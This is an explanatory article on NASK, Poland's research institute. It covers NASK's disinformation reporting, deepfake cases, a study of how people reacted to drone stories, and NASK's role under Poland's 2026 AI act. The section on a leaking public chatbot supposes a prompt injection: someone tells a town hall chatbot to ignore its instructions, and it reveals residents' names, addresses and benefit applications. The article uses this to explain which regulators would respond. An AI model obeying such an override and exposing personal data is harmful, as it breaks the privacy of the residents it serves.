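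A rejection doesn't always mean that the platform made a mistake. In the summer of 2025, NASK reported Polish-language YouTube ads in which the Israeli government blamed the UN for holding up aid to Gaza and disputed that there was a famine. NASK considered the ads propaganda, but Google left them up. A government's claims can be misleading without breaking an advertising rule, and NASK counts such a case the same way as a fake profile that a platform failed to remove.

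### More reports in 2026, and plans for 2027

Magdalena Wilczyńska, who heads NASK's Information Protection Division, gave newer figures in an interview with *Newsweek*. *Szefowa NASK ostrzega przed wyborami 2027. Wpływ Rosji może okazać się destrukcyjny* (Węgrowski, 2026) summarises the interview for the weekly *Wprost*, though its headline wrongly calls her the head of NASK. NASK sent platforms 65,000 reports about accounts and posts in the first half of 2026, compared with 45,000 to 46,000 in all of 2025. The daily rate nearly tripled, from about 125 to about 359.

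This doesn't mean there was three times as much disinformation. A report can concern one post or one account, so the discovery of a single large bot network can change the total for a whole year. This had already happened in 2025, when reports rose from 2,366 in the first quarter to 22,642 in the second, mostly because of fake accounts on X. Better tools, more analysts or a better-known reporting form would also raise the count, even if disinformation stayed at the same level. To measure a real change, NASK would have to check a random sample of Polish posts in the same way each year.

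Wilczyńska said that 60 to 80 percent of the 2025 reports led to removal or moderation, and the share in the published record is at the top of that range. She also complained that a false story can spread across social media in a few hours, while a platform may take a week to react. A post removed after a week still counts as a success in the statistics, although most of its readers may have seen it by then. A speaker quoted by UODO, Poland's data protection office, praised NASK's analyses and called for faster handling of high-risk cases, clear reasons for platforms' decisions and real opportunities to appeal.

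The parliamentary election of 2027 will be harder to monitor than the presidential one. Wilczyńska expects more than 6,000 candidates, any of whom could be impersonated by a fake profile. NASK wants to train the election committees and give them special channels for reporting such profiles. That seems sensible, because a little-known candidate's staff are more likely than NASK to notice a fake. Wilczyńska also expects chatbots and AI-generated influencers to spread disinformation. Bots can already vary the wording of their posts, which makes it harder to prove that the posts are part of the same campaign, so NASK plans to develop tools that analyse how a message spreads as well as its content.

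### Three kinds of fake

Fraudsters use deepfakes of well-known people to sell investments that don't exist. In the first half of 2024 they used the likenesses of more than 120 celebrities, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish research institute warns against deepfake videos featuring celebrities* (2024). Journalists accounted for 32 percent of the cases that NASK verified and politicians for 21 percent. Alicja Martinek of NASK advised viewers to consider the offer first, since a promise of easy riches is suspicious however good the video looks. She also listed technical signs of a fake, such as lips out of sync with the speech, a mechanical voice, and mistakes with numbers or grammatical gender. Those signs date from 2024, and as generators improve, their absence becomes weaker evidence that a video is real.

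In 2025 similar ads on Facebook used the faces of Polish doctors. They followed a fixed script in which a fake newsreader announced a scandal, then a fake doctor accused the medical profession of a conspiracy and recommended a miracle cure. A viewer who knows the script can recognise another ad like it even if the picture is flawless.

Political fakes can be harder to identify. After the drone incursion of September 2025, a video showed the Russian reporter Nikolai Dolgachev denying in Polish that Russia was responsible. Kaczmarczyk and colleagues thought that AI had probably been used to make him speak Polish. TikTok removed the video, while Facebook and Instagram labelled it false.

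In November 2026, after another violation of Polish airspace, people sent NASK a picture of F-16 jets chasing a missile. A spokeswoman, Paulina Zywar, said it was a deepfake and that NASK had reported it to the platforms, according to Geekweek Interia's *Nie daj się nabrać na zdjęcie polskich F-16. NASK ostrzega*. She didn't explain how the analysts knew. They may well have been right, but the public had to trust them. If NASK included the reason in its warning, such as an impossible detail in the picture, people could check the claim and learn what to look for next time.

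### How people reacted to the drone reports

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, more than ten Russian drones entered Polish airspace during a mass attack on Ukraine, according to a monitoring study on gov.pl. False stories followed at once. Some posts claimed that war had begun in Poland, and a popular story was that Ukraine had staged the incident to draw Poland into the war. The hashtag #tonienaszawojna ("not our war") gained more than 3 million views between 8 and 14 September, according to PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Some accounts that spread false stories had opposed vaccination during the pandemic.

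In "Drony w sieci narracji" ("Drones in a web of narratives"), which Polish media covered in December 2026, NASK studied how people reacted to such stories by showing them true and false reports about the drones. The researchers asked how credible each report was, whether respondents agreed with it and would share it, what emotions it aroused, and whether they had seen similar content before. The press coverage concentrates on the findings rather than on how many people took part and how NASK chose them, which affect how far the answers hold for Poles in general.

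On the whole, people found the true reports more credible than the false ones, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kto jest bardziej podatny na dezinformację?* (2026). The true reports more often caused fear, and the false ones anger and disgust. People's willingness to share a report, whether true or false, depended more on whether they agreed with it than on how credible they found it. Teaching people to spot fakes may therefore do less than hoped to stop the spread, because some people will share a doubtful story that suits their views.

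People who had seen similar false stories before found the false reports more credible and were more willing to share them. The study can't show that repeated exposure made them believe the reports. Someone who already distrusts Ukraine probably follows accounts that post such stories, so that distrust could explain both the exposure and the belief. People may also remember a story better if they agreed with it.

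People who had already seen similar content rated true reports more favourably too, which is another reason for caution. People willing to share one kind of report were also more often willing to share the other, according to naTemat's *Seniorzy odporniejsi na fejki niż młodzi. Zaskakujące wyniki badania NASK*. Some respondents may use social media more and give higher ratings to everything. To test whether exposure causes belief, researchers would have to choose at random who sees a story beforehand.

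Age also made a difference, while education made the least. Respondents aged up to 34 were more willing than older ones to share false reports, while those aged 65 and over were more likely to find the true reports credible. These are answers to different questions, so they don't prove that older people are better at telling true from false. Respondents also only stated what they would share, and they may behave differently when scrolling on their phones.

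Right-leaning respondents were more likely than left-leaning ones to agree with the false reports and to think that their authors had honest intentions. Left-leaning respondents more often suspected an intention to harm the Polish state. Rzeczpospolita's headline said that people on the right are more susceptible to disinformation, but the researchers limited their conclusions to the particular items in the study. This matters because people agree more readily with false stories that fit their politics. Stories that blame Ukraine may appeal more to one side, and a different set of falsehoods could have produced the opposite result.

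## What the law says: NASK's place in Poland's AI oversight

In 2026 parliament made a new body, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (AI Commission), Poland's AI regulator, rather than NASK. NASK has to share information about incidents with the commission and lend it experts when asked.

### Why Poland created a new regulator

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority. This regulator checks whether AI systems on sale or in use follow the rules, and it can order changes, withdraw a system or impose fines. It must be independent and impartial, and have enough staff who understand AI, data processing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, risks to health and safety, and the relevant standards.

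The digital ministry found no Polish institution that met these conditions, according to the government's explanatory memorandum, *Uzasadnienie*. The ministry considered dividing the job among existing regulators, but each would have needed the same kinds of specialists, and Poland has few of them. It also ruled out the digital minister, because the regulator has to be independent of the government administration.

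The same argument would rule out NASK, since the minister supervises it. NASK has many of the specialists that the AI Act calls for, but it also develops AI, so as a regulator it would have had to inspect its own work.

Poland's new law came almost a year late. The ministry wanted it to meet obligations that had applied since 2 August 2025, but President Karol Nawrocki signed it only in July 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026).

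### The AI Commission

Under the new act, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the AI Commission has seven members, and NASK appoints none of them. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house. The chair chooses two deputies through an open competition. The other four members come from the regulators for competition and consumer protection, financial markets, broadcasting and electronic communications.

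The AI Commission can inspect companies and public bodies, handle complaints and impose fines. For PLN 150, it gives binding opinions on whether a planned use of AI is legal. If it doesn't answer within 30 days, or 60 in a complicated case, the applicant's own reading of the law counts as the Commission's opinion. These deadlines give a small regulator a strong reason to get expert help quickly.

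The act doesn't cover research and development until someone tests a system in real-world conditions. HIVE AI can therefore experiment with PLLuM freely, but an assistant that answers citizens' questions would come under the AI Commission's supervision. The AI Act exempts some open-source systems, but not from the rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine.

The digital ministry provides the AI Commission's office, and ministry employees carry out the inspections. The act caps its cost to the state budget at PLN 23.74 million in 2027, about a twentieth of the subsidies NASK received in 2025.

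### What the act asks of NASK

The act names NASK only in Article 20(1)(6), which requires the AI Commission to cooperate with CSIRT NASK, the other two national incident response teams and the government's plenipotentiary for cybersecurity. They exchange the information they need to respond to incidents involving cybersecurity or the security of AI systems. The act also adds cooperation with the AI Commission to the national teams' tasks in the 2018 cybersecurity act.

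This narrow duty doesn't entitle the AI Commission to have NASK test a language model or check a suspicious video. Other provisions could give NASK such work, but they refer only to wider groups of institutions that include it.

| Provision | What NASK might do | How the act refers to NASK | Is NASK obliged to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 20(1)(6) | Exchange information about incidents | By name, as CSIRT NASK | Yes |
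| Article 55 | Help inspectors with technical questions | As a body under the digital minister's supervision | Yes, once the AI Commission asks |
| Article 102(2) | Write recommendations on good practice in using AI | As a research institute under the minister's supervision | Only if the minister assigns the task |
| Article 103(2) | Carry out AI programmes that the ministry funds | As a body under the minister's supervision | Depends on the programme |
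| Article 12(2) | Give its view before the AI Commission issues a binding opinion | As one of many state bodies | The act sets no duty to reply |
| Article 19(2) | Advise at a meeting, without a vote | As a public body, or through individual specialists | No, by invitation |

Article 55 could matter most in practice. It lets the AI Commission bring NASK's experts into an inspection, but only in "particularly justified cases", when the inspection can't go ahead without help. The experts would help the inspector find out how secure a system is and whether it meets the AI Act's requirements. They would normally get at least seven days' notice, or three in an urgent case.

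The AI Commission pays NASK a flat rate for each case, set at 1.5 percent of the average monthly wage in the business sector. If that wage were PLN 9,000, NASK would receive PLN 135, which wouldn't pay for a day of an expert's work. NASK would have to cover the rest of the cost.

The ministry's expectations are less definite than these duties. In the memorandum, it expected the institutions under it to provide technical experts when its own office had none. These included NASK, the Central IT Centre, the IDEAS Research Institute and the National Institute of Telecommunications, and the AI Commission could turn to any of them. The ministry singled out IDEAS for research programmes, but it declined to assign specific tasks to specific institutes because it couldn't predict how AI would develop.

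The AI Commission also has to set up a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test a system under its supervision, and the minister may provide the technology. The act doesn't give NASK that job, but NASK would be an obvious supplier because the ministry has already paid to expand the institute's AI laboratory.

### If a public chatbot leaks personal data

Suppose a town hall runs a chatbot that can look up residents' cases. Someone tells it to ignore its instructions, and it reveals other people's names, addresses and benefit applications.

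CSIRT NASK would handle the security incident once the town hall's report reached it through the team for that sector. Its specialists could help the town hall stop the leak and warn other offices that use the same software. They would also give the AI Commission any information it needed for the response.

The town hall would also have to report the leak to the head of UODO, the data protection office, normally within 72 hours of discovering it. UODO would decide whether the town hall had protected the data as required by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

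The AI Commission would look for a breach of the AI Act, and a leak alone doesn't prove one. The chatbot might, for example, not have told people they were talking to a machine. If it also assessed benefit claims, it could count as a high-risk system, and stricter cybersecurity requirements could apply. When the ministry wrote its memorandum, the EU was still revising the rules for such systems, including when the rules would take effect.

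Any resident could complain to the AI Commission, which could open proceedings lasting up to six months and warn the town hall to block access to the chatbot. If the chatbot posed a direct risk to people's fundamental rights, the Commission could order the town hall to stop using it after proceedings of no more than seven days.

UODO could therefore find a violation even if the AI Commission found none. The act requires the authorities to cooperate but doesn't put any of them in charge, so the town hall might have to explain the same events three times.

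### Who would check NASK's own systems?

NASK would have an interest in the result if the chatbot ran on PLLuM, because it leads the consortium that develops the model. CSIRT NASK would handle the incident, and the AI Commission might ask NASK's experts to find out what went wrong. Article 55 doesn't prevent an institute from helping to inspect a system that it built. The ministry would also have an interest, because it funds HIVE AI and employs the inspectors.

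The act gives the AI Commission some protection from the ministry. The Commission's members are independent, and so are the ministry's employees when they work on the Commission's behalf. Only the members can issue decisions about breaches. The chair cannot belong to a political party, and Parliament can dismiss the chair early only for reasons in the act, such as a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. The Commission must publish its decisions, and the parties to a case can challenge them in court.

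The ministry ruled out its own minister as regulator for lack of independence, yet it put the regulator's staff in the minister's office. In the explanatory memorandum (*Uzasadnienie*), the ministry responded to this concern by saying that the staff would be subordinate to the AI Commission's chair, but the act only requires the ministry's director general to cooperate with the chair on staffing. If the chair's term ends early, the minister also decides which deputy takes over until parliament appoints a successor.

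A minister who disliked an inspection could not legally stop it, but could leave the AI Commission short of staff. The act requires the minister to take action if the Commission lacks the resources it needs. That makes neglect harder to defend, though the minister who must fix a shortage may also have caused it.

Conflict-of-interest rules also bar the AI Commission's members and staff from working for institutions under its supervision and the minister's, which appears to rule out a second job at NASK. The ban doesn't cover specialists whom the chair invites to a meeting or experts whom NASK lends for an inspection. Inspectors must step aside if there is reason to doubt their impartiality, but it's unclear whether this applies to someone who only advises them. An expert from another NASK department might also have no personal stake in PLLuM, even though NASK does.

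None of this matters much when the AI Commission inspects a bank or an online shop, where NASK usually has nothing to gain or lose and its knowledge would be useful. For PLLuM and other systems that NASK helped to build, the AI Commission should use experts from outside both NASK and HIVE AI. Using another institute under the same minister would only partly solve the problem. Outsiders may be hard to find, since the consortium already includes several of the Polish institutions that know most about language models. The AI Commission could at least publish which institutions helped with each inspection, which the act doesn't expressly require.

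### The AI Commission's first months

The Sejm allowed only its Marshal, who presides over the chamber, or a group of 35 deputies to nominate the first chair (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*, 2026). On 10 September, 22 civil society organisations asked parliament to publish the list of candidates and hold a public hearing (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). By the next day parliament had scheduled a hearing, but there was only one candidate (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, 2026).

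The candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, deputy director of the digital ministry's GovTech department. A year earlier, she had been the ministry's contact person for the bill as director of the ministry's research and innovation department, according to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2025). So she knew the law well, but she came from the ministry that the regulator has to be independent of. In the memorandum, the ministry had argued that a vote in both houses would reduce the risk of a political appointment. But there was only one candidate, so parliament could only accept or reject an official from the ministry.

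The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September. She wanted the AI Commission to start with deepfake labelling, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The AI Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content had applied since 2 August. NASK has studied deepfake detection for years, but the Polish act names the broadcasting council as the AI Commission's partner on AI-generated images, sound and video in the media and on video platforms. Krzypkowska would have to bring NASK in by invitation or through an inspection, and even then a detector's result alone would be weak grounds for a fine.

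Complaints about AI were arriving by the end of September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), although the act's rules on complaints and inspections did not take effect until late October. By 2 November the AI Commission (Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji) had held its first meeting, opened its online services and begun recruiting for its Social Council, according to its website. The council will advise the commission and can ask it to open proceedings. Research institutes may nominate members, so NASK could put someone forward.

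In early December Krzypkowska said that most Polish companies didn't understand the rules on AI and that this was not entirely their fault, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Szefowa Komisji Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa AI* (2026). She said that explaining the rules was one of the AI Commission's tasks. NASK could help by writing recommendations on good practice, if the minister commissions them. The announcements on the AI Commission's homepage in early November didn't mention any work with NASK, but the Commission had only just started and might not announce routine exchanges about incidents anyway.
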